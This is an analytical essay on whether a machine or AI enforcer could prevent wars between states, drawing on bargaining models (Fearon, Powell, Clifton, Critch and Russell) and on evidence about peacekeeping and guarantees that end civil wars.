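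Blattman argues that Vladimir Putin and his advisers grossly underestimated the difficulty of invading Ukraine, in a system where bad news did not reach the leader. An enforcer could publish an accurate estimate of the odds, but such a leader might ignore it, so this problem differs from the hidden information in Fearon's account.

AI systems might avoid this kind of self-deception and still fail to agree. Clifton considers agents that always choose the action with the best expected result, given their beliefs. Apart from some implausible exceptions, only private information, an inability to commit or poor coordination can lead such agents to an outcome they all dislike. An enforcer directly addresses the inability to commit, but poor coordination can persist even if every commitment is perfectly credible.

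For example, suppose A and B each commit themselves before the talks to fight rather than take less than 0.55 a year. Each demand is within the bargaining range, and each state reasonably bets that the other will ask for less. But the demands add up to 1.1, the province yields only 1, and neither state can now back down.

Clifton warns that a greater ability to make commitments could make such clashes more common. Agents could reduce the risk by making their commitments conditional, for instance by agreeing in advance to bargain again if their demands are incompatible. An enforcer could help by upholding only agreements that both parties had signed, so that neither could use it to back a one-sided ultimatum.

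### How far punishment reaches

Optimists can also reply that, however common these motives are, a leader who finds no settlement attractive may still fear punishment, so the enforcer can prevent an attack. Jackson and Morelli's model supports this reply, because in it neither leader wants war, however biased they are, if its costs are high enough compared with the spoils.

For each motive in the province example, the table gives the expected penalty above which A would leave an even split alone. The penalty has to be this large for whoever makes the decision.

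| Reason for attacking | Surplus from settling | Expected penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader counts the country's gains three times over | Still large enough for a deal if B's leader is unbiased | 4 |
| Ruling faction needs a victory to stay in power | None for the faction | 1.5 |
| Leader values the glory of war at 6 | None for the leader | 4 |
| Each state counts the other's loss as twice an equal gain | None for the two together | 2 |
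| Leader wrongly sees a 90% chance of winning | Unchanged but unseen | 4.4 |
| A cares only about how little B has | None for A | No penalty is enough |

These figures depend on the strength assumed for each motive, and stronger motives would need larger penalties. Still, all of them except the one for pure spite are below the 5.2 needed to restrain a state with a decisive lead in AI. An enforcer strong enough to solve the hardest commitment problem in the example could also deter many leaders who would reject any bargain.

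The main difficulty is making the leader feel the penalty. Suppose the leader who values glory at 6 feels only a tenth of what the country gains and loses. Peace is then worth 1 to the leader, and war is worth 0.8 plus 6 for glory, or 6.8. To deter the attack, the enforcer would have to threaten A with a loss of 58, almost three times the value of the whole province. Punishing the leader personally would work better, but the enforcer would need some power to reach a head of government inside a hostile country.

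The enforcer could also take away the gains from war. A leader with a bias of 5 would ignore any expected fine on the country below 10, the value of A's entire half of the province. But the same leader would stay at peace if the chance of the enforcer confiscating the winnings were more than two in three, since the leader cares mostly about the winnings. Helping B defend itself works similarly. The ruling faction in Powell's model would accept an even split if the enforcer cut A's chance of winning from 50% to below about 37%. Defence is also the only option if A acts out of pure spite and does not care about its own losses, because the enforcer then has to ensure that an attack leaves B no worse off.

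Defence also has the advantage of working whatever the attacker believes, while a threat deters only as far as its target believes it. If the overconfident leader thinks the enforcer will catch only half of all breaches, when it actually catches every one, the penalty has to be 8.8 instead of 4.4 to deter him.

Powell's account of Hitler's decisions in August 1939 shows how a threat can have some effect and still fail. On 22 August Hitler told his commanders that the Western powers would probably not intervene if Germany attacked Poland. Three days later he ordered the attack for the next morning, but he cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Germany still invaded on 1 September. Powell thought that Britain and Germany would eventually have gone to war even with complete information, though he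 acknowledged that nobody can test this. An enforcer able to stop the invasion could have done so without convincing Hitler of anything.

### How many wars come from untrustworthy promises

If commitment problems cause most wars, the other causes matter less to the case for an enforcer. Blattman reports that some scholars attribute every long war in history to shifts in power and the commitment problems they create. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) provides statistical evidence for a weaker version of this claim, based on 103 wars between states since the Napoleonic era, each with at least a thousand battle deaths.

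Half of these wars lasted about four months or less. Wars that ended within a year made up 72% of the total but caused only 5% of the battle deaths. The 10% of wars that were both long and intense caused 86%. If commitment problems caused those few wars, an enforcer that solved only those problems could prevent most battle deaths, though most wars would still happen.

Weisiger had no direct measure of how much governments feared decline, so he used the change in the two sides' relative power over the ten years before each war. His index of power combines population, the size and cost of the armed forces, industrial production and energy use. Wars that followed larger shifts lasted longer, killed more people and took up more of the participants' national income. His estimates imply that if the shift is one standard deviation larger, a war is 25–30% less likely to end at any given moment. The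 finding holds across many versions of the analysis that control for factors such as terrain and the number of countries involved. Without controls, the relationship is in the same direction but is not statistically significant.

Weisiger argues that wars with other causes tend to stay limited, because fighting soon corrects mistaken expectations and a leader who fights for private benefit can continue only while the public believes the war is in its interest. A state that fears decline has no such reason to stop until it has removed the threat. He argues that the worst wars are those in which one side concludes that no amount of harm will ever deter the other, and so refuses any settlement that leaves the enemy government in place. An enforcer's threat to punish an attack would not reassure a government that believed this, but its ability to block one might.

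The measure misses the Crimean War, in which Britain feared that Russia would gain power by taking Constantinople, because that gain had not yet happened. It also gives a high score to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, in which Weisiger found no clear sign that either side feared decline. To avoid relying on the statistics alone, he examined individual wars, including three drawn at random. The only long and intense war of the three was Paraguay's war against Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s, and he found evidence of a serious fear of decline there too.

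Weisiger compares wars only with other wars, so his results concern how destructive a war becomes once it has started, not how many wars commitment problems cause or how often a large shift in power passes peacefully. Blattman warns that studying only the cases where peace failed makes common conditions look like causes. For instance, historians later blamed the continental war that began in 1914 on the foolishness of European leaders, but those leaders had come through several crises in the previous fifteen years without such a war.

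Some wars have several causes, which would also complicate any count of wars by cause. Weisiger knew of no variable that reliably identifies which cause is at work in a particular war. Blattman argues that unchecked power, uncertainty and shifts in power narrowed the range of possible compromises over Ukraine until Putin's ideology and misperceptions could lead him to invade. Shifting power may help to explain the timing of the invasion, he argues, but it was not the reason for it.

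Removing one cause can be enough to prevent such a war. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 75%. That shift alone would not cause a war, even without an enforcer, because the two states' demands would total only 19.4, and the province is worth 20. If B's leader also expects a private gain of 1 from fighting, the total rises to 20.4 and B attacks. With an enforcer, B can get an even split worth 10. Its leader still expects the private gain but values war at only 9, so B accepts.

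## The case that the conflict moves to the choice of enforcer

Suppose A and B lack the motives that trouble the skeptics. Both governments are level-headed, want the province only for its yield, and would accept a machine that punished whoever broke the peace. They still have to set the terms of the peace it enforces. If the rules give A 0.58 of the yield every year, A has won nearly everything it could hope to gain by bargaining, and B cannot undo the result alone. On this view, writing the rules settles the dispute, so the rivals will compete over the rules as hard as they did over the province.

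### Rules inherit the quarrels they settle

The argument has an older version about voting. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, reviewed a generation of research into which outcomes people's preferences alone would make stable. Such outcomes turned out to be rare, if they exist at all. With three voters and three options, for example, each option can lose to another by two votes to one, so some majority always wants to switch. In practice the rules stop the process, for instance by fixing which vote comes last. Riker therefore urged political scientists to study institutions, but he called these "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants".

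The blog post *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011) explains why rules are only somewhat more stable than outcomes. Rules are "just more alternatives in the policy space", and people can replace one set with another. Whoever dislikes what the rules produce has a reason to dislike the rules, though discontent with the rules probably takes longer to show. In the province, A prefers 0.58 to 0.42 and so prefers the rulebook that leads to 0.58, even if the machine enforcing it is perfectly honest.

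The parallel with voting is incomplete because a new majority can overturn what an old one decided, whereas A and B can change the enforcer's rules only if both agree. Their rules should therefore last much longer than a legislature's. But the loser has little hope of a better bargain later, so the original choice matters more.

### Why firmer enforcement can make agreement harder

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this problem. States that want to cooperate have to choose one of several workable agreements before they face the problem of keeping it. Most research had concentrated on keeping agreements, and the standard finding was that states cooperate more easily if they care about the future, because they then have more to lose by cheating. Fearon accepted this but pointed out that caring about the future also gives states more reason to hold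 out for better terms.

Suppose engineers offer two designs for the machine. A's design gives A 0.58 a year and B 0.42, and B's design reverses the shares. Both sides prefer either design to war, which is worth 0.4 a year to each. Holding out for its own design can gain a side 0.16 if the terms reopen after a year, but twenty times as much, or 3.2, if they never reopen.

A state also loses by holding out. Suppose each side has to keep its army on alert until they agree, which leaves it 0.3 a year. A state that gave way would get 0.42, so it loses 0.12/12 = 0.01 for each month it waits. If the terms last a year, waiting another month is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will give way in that month is above 0.01/0.16, or about 6%. If the terms last forever, a chance of 0.3% is enough.

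In Fearon's model, the two sides can end up in a standoff in which each is just stubborn enough to make the other indifferent between waiting and giving way. The average delay is then

g / (r × (s − g)),

where g is the yearly gap between the two deals, s is what the two sides together lose each year without a deal, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. Here g is 0.16, s is 0.4 and r is about 0.05, so the standoff lasts 13 years on average. The same reasoning gives eight months if the terms last only a year. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

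Reaching a permanent deal this way wastes most of the surplus. Each side can expect no more than the 8.4 it would have had by giving way at the start. Together they get 16.8, compared with 20 from an immediate agreement and 16 from war. Neither attacks, because giving way is still slightly better than fighting.

A deadline could turn the standoff into a war. If A is about to grow much stronger, B will attack unless the enforcer is in place by then. Suppose the two sides share equally if both give way and fight at even odds if neither does. Each side then does better by holding out if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will give way, and both could easily think so.

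A stronger enforcer also gives the parties more to disagree about. Once its chance of winning has risen to 80%, A could get 12.8 by attacking. A's own design is worth 11.6 to it, so an expected penalty above 1.2 keeps it at peace. B's design is worth only 8.4 to A, so the penalty has to exceed 4.4. An enforcer with an expected penalty of 1 could uphold neither design, so haggling would be pointless. One with a penalty of 3 could uphold only A's design, and B might as well accept it at once. One with a penalty of 5 could uphold either design, so each side would have a reason to hold out for its own. Fearon likewise found that states bargain hard only when they expect more than one agreement to be enforceable.

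His best historical evidence comes from arms control. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a method of inspection, and their talks were mostly for show. Inspection was not the only difficulty, since Secretary of State Dulles also hoped to get better terms by outlasting the Soviet economy in an arms race. Reconnaissance satellites then let each side check on the other without entering its territory. Serious bargaining followed and led to the SALT I agreements of 1972. By then the main obstacles were the terms, such as how many missile defences each side could have, where they could be placed and which missiles would count.

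Trade talks followed a similar course in the Uruguay Round, which began in the 1980s. The United States and the European Community three times let a deadline set by the US Congress pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. In Fearon's view, they bargained so hard because they expected the outcome to bind them. He also noted that governments quickly agree on short-lived measures, such as joint intervention in currency markets, but that border disputes and civil wars often continue for years when a settlement may last indefinitely.

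These comparisons are rough, as Fearon acknowledged. He had no good measure of how much leaders cared about the future, and domestic politics or complexity can also delay a treaty. His model also allows only two possible deals. Standard bargaining theory predicts that if A and B could choose any design and knew exactly what each would lose by waiting, they would agree immediately, perhaps on a design worth 0.5 to each. Even with a free choice of design, hidden resolve can bring the standoff back, because a determined state may have to wait a long time to prove its resolve. Fearon claims only that long delays become more likely, and that limited claim about enforcement still holds.

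### What the rules would have to contain

A machine with weapons would need instructions on much more than how to divide a yearly yield. It would first need a baseline from which to measure breaches. Russia and Japan have long disputed the southern Kuril islands, and Fearon notes that they have lost trade and investment both would have liked as a result. Each could sign a rule against taking the other's territory and still believe that the rule gave it the islands. Russia would win if the machine protected whoever held the islands on its first day, but Japan might win if the machine restored the border of some earlier year.

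The parties would also have to define a breach. An invasion is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether the machine should punish a state for massing troops near the border, cutting off a neighbour's fuel or breaking into the computers that run its power grid. Each rival would want to ban the methods the other is better at. A state with a large economy and a small army would want to outlaw troop movements but allow sanctions. Even if both agreed on what counts as a breach, they could disagree about how much evidence to require before the machine acts, since a low standard favours whichever side expects to be the victim.

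No list would cover every case. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, observes that people who design institutions provide ways to fill gaps and change rules partly because they know they cannot foresee everything. In one of his examples, the US Senate tidied up its rules in 1806 and, possibly by accident, dropped the procedure that let a simple majority end a debate. As a result, a single senator could keep any debate open until 1917. A machine that enforced the 1806 rules exactly as written would have kept that omission in place.

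New technology would make such gaps common. If someone invents a weapon that the treaty does not cover, the machine could allow it, which favours the inventor, forbid it, which favours the rival, or ask the parties. The parties would then have to bargain without a rule, and the side that gains from the gap would have no reason to hurry. A broad instruction, such as a ban on anything that threatens the balance of power, would cover more cases but would leave the machine to decide what the balance is.

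Treaties often deal with surprises by releasing states from some of their obligations. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) note that the World Trade Organization allows its members to alter their obligations in unusual circumstances. A similar clause could make A and B more willing to sign, because neither would have to fear that the machine would hold it to a ruinous rule. But somebody has to decide which circumstances are unusual. If each party decides for itself, a rising A can call its own growth unusual to escape its obligations, and the commitment problem returns.

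The last item is who may amend the rules. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment, and many delegates who met to replace them in 1787 wanted an easier procedure. Two rivals cannot settle amendments by majority vote. Requiring both to consent protects each from the other, but it also lets whichever side benefits from an outdated rule keep it forever. Giving the machine the power to amend would avoid this, but the machine could then rewrite the settlement.

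Shepsle shows that people can fight over an amendment rule itself. The Senate's rules provide that they continue from one Congress to the next, and that ending debate on a change to them takes two-thirds of the senators voting. He imagines a majority leader who announces that each new Congress starts afresh and may choose its rules by simple majority. If most senators support him, the old rule no longer applies, whatever its text says. Shepsle concludes that groups that govern themselves cannot bind themselves, because the people bound by the rules also decide whether to follow them. A machine that neither A nor B controls could keep enforcing an amendment rule when those bound by it tried to set it aside. Its interpretation of the rule would then be final, which gives both sides another reason to care what that interpretation is.

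### What "impartial" can mean

A machine can apply its rules impartially, treating the same act the same way whichever state commits it, with neither state able to give it secret instructions. Engineers could at least try to test for this. But rules that treat both sides alike can still favour one of them, and engineers cannot determine whether they should by testing the machine's behaviour.

Both A and B could object to an even split, although it gives them the same amount. Once A has an 80% chance of winning a war, fighting is worth 0.64 a year to it, and A could call the even split a gift to B. B could reply that strength creates no right to anything. If A seized part of the province last year, B could also object to equal shares of what remains and demand its land back first. An enforcer could apply equal shares, shares that match military strength, or the return of past conquests with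 perfect consistency, and the definition of a machine enforcer doesn't determine which principle it should use.

The machine's makers could also bias how it handles doubtful cases, on purpose or by accident. A language model learns from text that may present one country's side of a dispute more fully than the other's. The rivals could give a candidate system thousands of invented disputes, then swap the countries' names or translate the case into the other side's language, and see whether the verdict changed. This would be much better than waiting for real cases, because if a system favoured one state in 60% of close calls, the two states might need about a hundred rulings to tell this apart from chance.

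Vague rules may be easier to sign, but they make such a bias matter more because they leave more cases open. Suppose 5% of the yield each year depends on close calls. A system that gave A 60% of them instead of half would move 0.005 a year from B to A, worth 0.1 in all, compared with 3.2 for the choice between the two designs. If half the yield depended on close calls, the same bias would be worth 1, and B would have good reason to examine the machine as closely as the treaty.

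Building the system jointly could address hidden bias. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay, considers several AI systems of similar ability that together build a far more capable arbitrator. Each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The essay's preferred arbitrator only verifies whether a party sincerely intends to keep a promise and does not handle punishment. Parties with very different ideas about good laws might accept it, because they would only need to believe that voluntary promises are useful.

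With fewer rules, there is less to fight about. But this kind of arbitrator is not a machine enforcer. A could sincerely promise an even split today, then change its mind or its government after growing stronger, and the arbitrator could not stop it. The arbitrator would also be expensive. According to the essay, it would probably have to stay far ahead of the systems it examines and keep growing as they improve, and the gains might not always cover the expense. Even a large advantage in intelligence may not be enough to read another mind, since researchers still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

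### Binding oneself before the enforcer exists

Both sides must cooperate to build a shared enforcer, but either can bind itself alone and so try to set the terms in advance. Suppose A visibly and irrevocably commits itself to fight rather than accept less than 0.59 a year. B must then choose between 0.41 a year, worth 8.2, and a war worth 8, so it takes the 0.41. By moving first, A has captured nearly the whole surplus, and the enforcer will later uphold that division.

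B can see this too, so each has a reason to commit first, which makes this a commitment race. A state in a hurry may bind itself without knowing whether its rival already has, and if both demand 0.59, they clash in the way Clifton warned about.

Caution does not easily prevent this. Suppose the two states share equally and get 10 each if neither commits. If B has not committed, A gets 11.8 by committing and 10 by holding back. If B has committed, A gets 8 by committing and 8.2 by holding back. Committing is therefore better unless A thinks there is at least a 90% chance that B has committed. If both would demand only 0.55, the threshold falls to 50%. Extreme demands make the race worse because a state that gives way gets so little that it has hardly any reason to be careful.

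A commitment helps its maker only if the rival can see it and believes it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the example of two drivers racing towards each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve. The essay says that advanced AI systems may not be able to read each other's intentions, since they may be as opaque as human brains and less similar to one another. But a simple mechanism can convince a rival who can't read the mind behind it. The essay mentions nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built so that sensor readings alone could trigger them. A state might similarly give its negotiations to a program that can accept only one set of terms.

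Such devices can back threats as well as peaceful agreements, so it matters a good deal whether states can bind themselves before they can build an enforcer together. If they can, they may already have made demands they cannot withdraw by the time the enforcer exists. The enforcer could refuse to uphold a deal that one side had extorted this way, but the two sides may already have fought by then.

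### Ways to make the choice easier

One reply is that the parties can start with the small agreements that *Freeing Thucydides* proposes. Starting small lowers the stakes of each negotiation, and Fearon adds that repeated talks within one institution create precedents that help later negotiators agree. Once A and B have divided a fishing ground equally, both may see an equal division of the province as the natural solution.

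Without such a precedent, short agreements may not reduce losses at all. In the example with yearly terms, each standoff lasts only eight months on average, but a new one begins whenever the terms reopen. The two sides then spend 40% of their time in standoffs, and their long-run loss is 3.2, the same as in a single long standoff over permanent terms.

Short agreements also fail where an enforcer is needed most. Against a rising A, B needed 24 years of enforcement to accept an even split. It would need 17 under its own design and about 50 under A's. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that the first small agreements will soon lead to a permanent one. If both sides expect this, they have reason to bargain over the first agreement as they would over the permanent one.

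When more than two powers are involved, those ready to agree can make holding out less attractive by threatening to go ahead without the others. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the talks on the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that created Europe's single market. But Fearon limits the point to states that an agreement can do without, and an enforcer meant to prevent war between A and B cannot leave out either of them.

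A and B could also flip a fair coin to choose between the designs. Each would have an even chance of getting 11.6 or 8.4, an average of 10, and they would avoid the 3.2 that a standoff would waste. The loser would still get slightly more than it could expect from a war at even odds, so it would have no reason to fight over the result. *Freeing Thucydides* similarly suggests that parties whose goals exclude each other would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight.

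The hard part of a lottery is agreeing on the odds. If the coin picks A's design 60% of the time, A expects 10.32 and B 9.68, so the two can argue about the odds just as they argued about the shares. A stronger A would demand better odds. A lottery is most useful when the designs allow no compromise, because the odds can still be set at any value. It is less useful when one design would leave the loser worse off than war, because the loser would then attack after the draw unless an enforcer were already in place to stop it.

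Another reply uses the rivals' disagreement about the future. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how a machine should act for two owners who want different things and have different beliefs. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by its own beliefs. If the owners share beliefs, the machine can find such a policy by giving each owner's interests a fixed weight and maximising the total, but this method does not work in general when their beliefs differ.

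Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second rule, though neither cares about the colour. Critch and Russell prove that a robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot give each of them an expected 27.

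Under their theorem, the machine should multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. The owner whose predictions come true gains influence, and each owner expects to be that one.

A and B could use this to choose between their designs. Suppose A is 90% sure that a new kind of reactor will pass its test next year, and B is 90% sure that it will fail. They agree to adopt A's design if the reactor passes and B's if it fails. Each then expects 0.9 × 11.6 + 0.1 × 8.4 = 11.28, more than the 10 each would get from an even split. Both are willing to sign, although their expectations add up to more than the province is worth and one of them will be disappointed. Critch and Russell hope that such arrangements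 will make joint ownership of powerful AI attractive enough to prevent a race between nations.

The disappointed side may then regret the deal. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the owners still uphold it after its hidden bets are settled. An enforcer could make them uphold it, within limits. After two surprises like the reactor test, the weights would be 81 to 1, and a machine that followed them strictly could leave B with nothing. B could then expect to gain 8 by fighting at even odds, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 8 to deter it. The parties could instead guarantee each side a minimum share, but this would make the bets smaller.

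The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them in response. States that hide their strength are unlikely to meet this condition. The model doesn't cover owners who keep acting in the world after they build the machine, as states would. A could sabotage the reactor test or rig its result to win the bet.

Even if all these conditions held, the owners would still have to choose the starting weights. Any policy that follows the rule from some pair of starting weights is Pareto-optimal, and the theorem does not determine which pair to use. A and B will each want a larger weight for themselves, for the same reason that they wanted different designs.

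## What enforced agreements have achieved so far

Nobody has tried a machine enforcer, but outside powers have guaranteed many peace agreements, and researchers have run bargaining experiments in which people could not trust each other's promises. If the optimists are right, fighting should become much rarer once someone enforces a deal.

### Promises in the laboratory

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tried to separate the effects of private information and the commitment problem. This is difficult to do with historical records, because a government that fears a rival's growth is often also unsure of that rival's strength or resolve. In a laboratory, an experimenter can add or remove one problem without changing the rest of the game and count how often the players end up in conflict.

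In the province example, B attacks a rising A if A cannot promise restraint, and settles if it can. Quek's players behaved broadly as this predicts, and the commitment problem made conflict much more common. Private information made no significant difference.

That null result is limited because Quek tested private information while power was shifting. When the shift alone gives B enough reason to fight, uncertainty about A's strength can add little. Rivals whose strength is stable might still fight because of what they hide from each other, as Russia and Japan arguably did in 1904. A sharp increase also does not mean that conflict would vanish if every promise were binding. An enforcer would not stop people from turning down offers they consider unfair, which they do in many bargaining experiments even when refusing costs them money.

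Players in a laboratory also risk only a little money. To check whether the result was realistic, Quek examined how Japan's leaders decided on war with the United States in 1941, and he reports that the history is consistent with the experiments. Japan relied on imported oil, and after the American embargo that summer its leaders expected the country to grow weaker each month they waited.

### Guarantees that end civil wars

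Civil wars are a hard test for a guarantor because rebels who make peace with their government usually have to disband their army, and then they cannot resist if the government breaks the agreement. After a war between two states, each can keep its army.

Suppose A is a government and B a rebel movement, fighting over the province at even odds. They agree on equal shares and B disarms, which raises A's chance of winning a new war to 95%. A is now as dominant as the state with a decisive lead in AI, and the expected penalty needed to restrain it is the same, 5.2. If the guarantor fails, B can expect only 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. Fighting on is worth 8 to B, so disarming is better only if B thinks the guarantor is at least 78% likely to hold A to the deal.

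In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter compared how wars ended between 1940 and 1990. Negotiations settled 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. Most civil wars continued until one side surrendered, was driven out or was destroyed. But negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise, whatever the combatants' original goals, ideology or ethnicity. If hatred or incompatible aims had been the main obstacle, a promise of outside protection should not have helped so much.

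Her later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers every civil war from 1940 to 1992. It treats a settlement as a sequence of decisions about whether to start talks, whether to compromise and whether to carry out the agreement. Walter says that talks "almost always" succeeded when outsiders helped, whether by verifying the transition or by enforcing it. She argues that resolving the issues behind a war is easier than designing credible guarantees for the agreement.

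In *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, Walter counts 41 civil wars, in 17 of which the combatants negotiated. Talks ended about eight of the wars, a fifth of the total. The evidence on guarantees comes from only these 17 sets of talks, and judging two or three of them differently would noticeably weaken the pattern.

Outside powers also choose which agreements to guarantee. A government would rather send its soldiers to a country where both sides are tired of fighting, and combatants who intend to keep a deal have more reason to invite foreign troops. Guarantees would therefore look effective even if they did little.

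Combatants may also want a guarantor for reasons other than protection. The political scientist Anjali Dayal, interviewed in the Ralph Bunche Institute's *How UN Peacekeeping Failures Shape Peace Processes* (2021), explains the usual theory that each side can disarm without trusting its enemy, as long as it trusts the United Nations. She asks why some parties still turn to the UN when they have seen its missions fail and have good reason to think it cannot protect them. If they want money or international recognition, for example, a guarantor's presence is poor evidence that its guarantee made the peace last.

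### Peacekeepers and the return of war

Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied what happens after fighting stops. In *Q&A*, an interview with Legatis (2011), she says her book *Does Peacekeeping Work?* answers its title question with "a clear and resounding yes". Peacekeeping halves the risk that a country returns to war. According to Fortna, peacekeepers make war less attractive and peace more rewarding, and they calm each side's fears about the other's intentions.

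The second effect may explain how lightly armed missions achieve so much. An expected penalty just above 0.4 was enough to keep the peace in the province when the main danger was a surprise attack. Soldiers who patrol a ceasefire line and warn of an attack could provide an expected penalty of that size.

Fortna describes these peacekeeping missions as short of money and staff, with ambiguous mandates and troops who may not share a language. Paris (2014) writes in a blog post that peacekeeping forces are more effective when they are better financed and armed. This is encouraging for optimists about a machine enforcer, which could have far greater resources than any UN mission.

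Peacekeepers are not sent at random, however, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose that without peacekeepers war would resume after 20% of easy ceasefires and 60% of difficult ones, and that peacekeepers halve both risks. If they go only to the difficult ceasefires, war resumes after 30% of the ceasefires with peacekeepers and 20% of those without, so peacekeepers look harmful. If they go only to the easy ones, the figures are 10% and 60%, so peacekeepers seem to cut the risk by five sixths. Fortna tried to correct for this by controlling for conditions that affect both where peacekeepers go and how hard peace is to keep. She concluded that they tend to go to the difficult cases, which would hide part of their effect.

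Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the statistical research on peacekeeping in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They found an extraordinarily strong correlation between peacekeepers and peace, despite well-known problems with the missions. Dayal counts 14 or 16 large studies that find peacekeeping effective. Ratner, summarizing the review, adds that violence against civilians consistently falls when peacekeepers arrive, often substantially. Walter and Fortna were partly reviewing their own findings, but the agreement among so many studies is hard to dismiss. Walter, Howard and Fortna were much less certain about how peacekeeping works. They called for research into which practices, mandates and mixes of troops make the difference, which anyone designing a machine to do the same job would need to know.

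Most people associate peacekeeping with its failures. Fortna, in History News Network's *Virginia Page Fortna*, names Rwanda, Srebrenica and Mogadishu and points out that these are the stories that make the news. The failures are still informative because in each case outside powers could have done more than they were willing to do. The United States pulled out of Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in a 1993 battle in Mogadishu. When the genocide in Rwanda began the next year, the UN Security Council cut its small force there instead of reinforcing it.

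### When outsiders press for terms

A strong guarantee cannot make up for every kind of bad bargain. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring, penalties and rewards help former enemies stay at peace, but argue that the terms may matter more. A peace is precarious if either side believes it could get a better deal by fighting again. They found that ceasefires resulting from third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail, and that ceasefires were more likely to last after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles.

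After one side has won for a long time, both sides can tell what another war would bring. Suppose everyone can see that A, the side that is ahead, has an 80% chance of winning. A settlement that gives A 0.7 a year needs no enforcer, because war is worth only 0.64 a year to A and 0.16 to B. But if outsiders who want to stop the killing press for an even split, A could gain a total of 2.8 by attacking as soon as the outsiders lose interest.

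Whether outside pressure helps a ceasefire last depends largely on the kind of pressure. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, collected every case of outside pressure in a sample of ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Ceasefires were more likely to break down after diplomatic pressure, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and peace lasted longer after military pressure. Because outsiders choose where to get involved, she also matched the most similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and the results held. Werner and Yuen's finding may therefore apply mainly to outsiders who use less forceful methods. Pressure from an enforcer with its own weapons would be closer to military pressure, and such an enforcer could uphold terms that a diplomat could not, though some terms would take much more force to uphold than others.

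Even a successful guarantor may leave the dispute unresolved. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, a former UN secretary-general, believed that peacekeeping makes it easier to negotiate a lasting peace. *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* dismisses such hopes as "wishful thinking more than reality". One reason for doubt is that parties who no longer fear an attack have less reason to make painful concessions. Dayal describes Cyprus as one of the best cases of traditional peacekeeping, with UN soldiers standing between the two sides as the theory expects. They have been there since 1964, and the island still has no settlement. That is a success if the only aim is to prevent war, but the two sides are still missing out on whatever they would have gained from a final agreement.

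### Wars inside states

Most armed conflicts happen within countries, where a government is already supposed to punish violence. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Only eight were between states, also a record. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that in the other 57, a government was fighting rebels within its own country. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counts six conflicts between states and also finds that most of the fighting was internal. If governments cannot keep the peace at home, an enforcer may not be able to keep it between countries.

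Counting deaths gives a different result from counting conflicts. In 2025, a single interstate war, between Russia and Ukraine, killed at least 94,700 people, about 62% of all battle-related deaths in the world.

The count also omits every dispute that did not lead to war. Within any country, people quarrel constantly over land, debts and elections, and hardly any of these quarrels turn into armed conflict. There are far fewer pairs of hostile states. A list of wars therefore can't show whether an enforcer reduces the risk of armed conflict, which would require comparing similar disputes with and without one.

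More importantly, the government in a civil war is one of the fighters. Rebels who make peace have to rely on courts and police that their enemy commands. Such a government fails the condition that no party can redirect the enforcer on its own.

Governments and other guarantors can fail because they are weak, partisan or captured by one side, and the consequences differ. Suppose A has grown strong enough to have an 80% chance of beating B alone, and an armed enforcer upholds an even split with forces equal to 30% of A's and B's combined. As before, assume that the chance of winning depends only on the size of the forces. If the enforcer always defends the victim, A's chance falls to 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. Attacking is then worth about 9.8 to A, slightly less than the 10 it already has.

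A weak enforcer lacks either the forces or the will to use them. With forces of this size, A attacks unless it thinks the enforcer is at least 95% likely to fight. If the enforcer's forces equal half of the two states' combined forces, a 66% chance of intervention is enough to deter A.

A partisan enforcer punishes only one side. If it watches B closely but doesn't punish A for attacking, B can expect 3.2 from a war, the same as without an enforcer. B also has to keep its own promises, and if it disarmed because it trusted the enforcer, it will do even worse.

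If A captures the enforcer, B has to fight both, and B's chance of winning drops from 20% to about 15%. B would be better off with no enforcer. If the enforcer's forces equal half of the two states' combined forces, B's chance drops to 13%. So the extra strength that makes up for doubts about whether the enforcer will act also makes its capture more dangerous.

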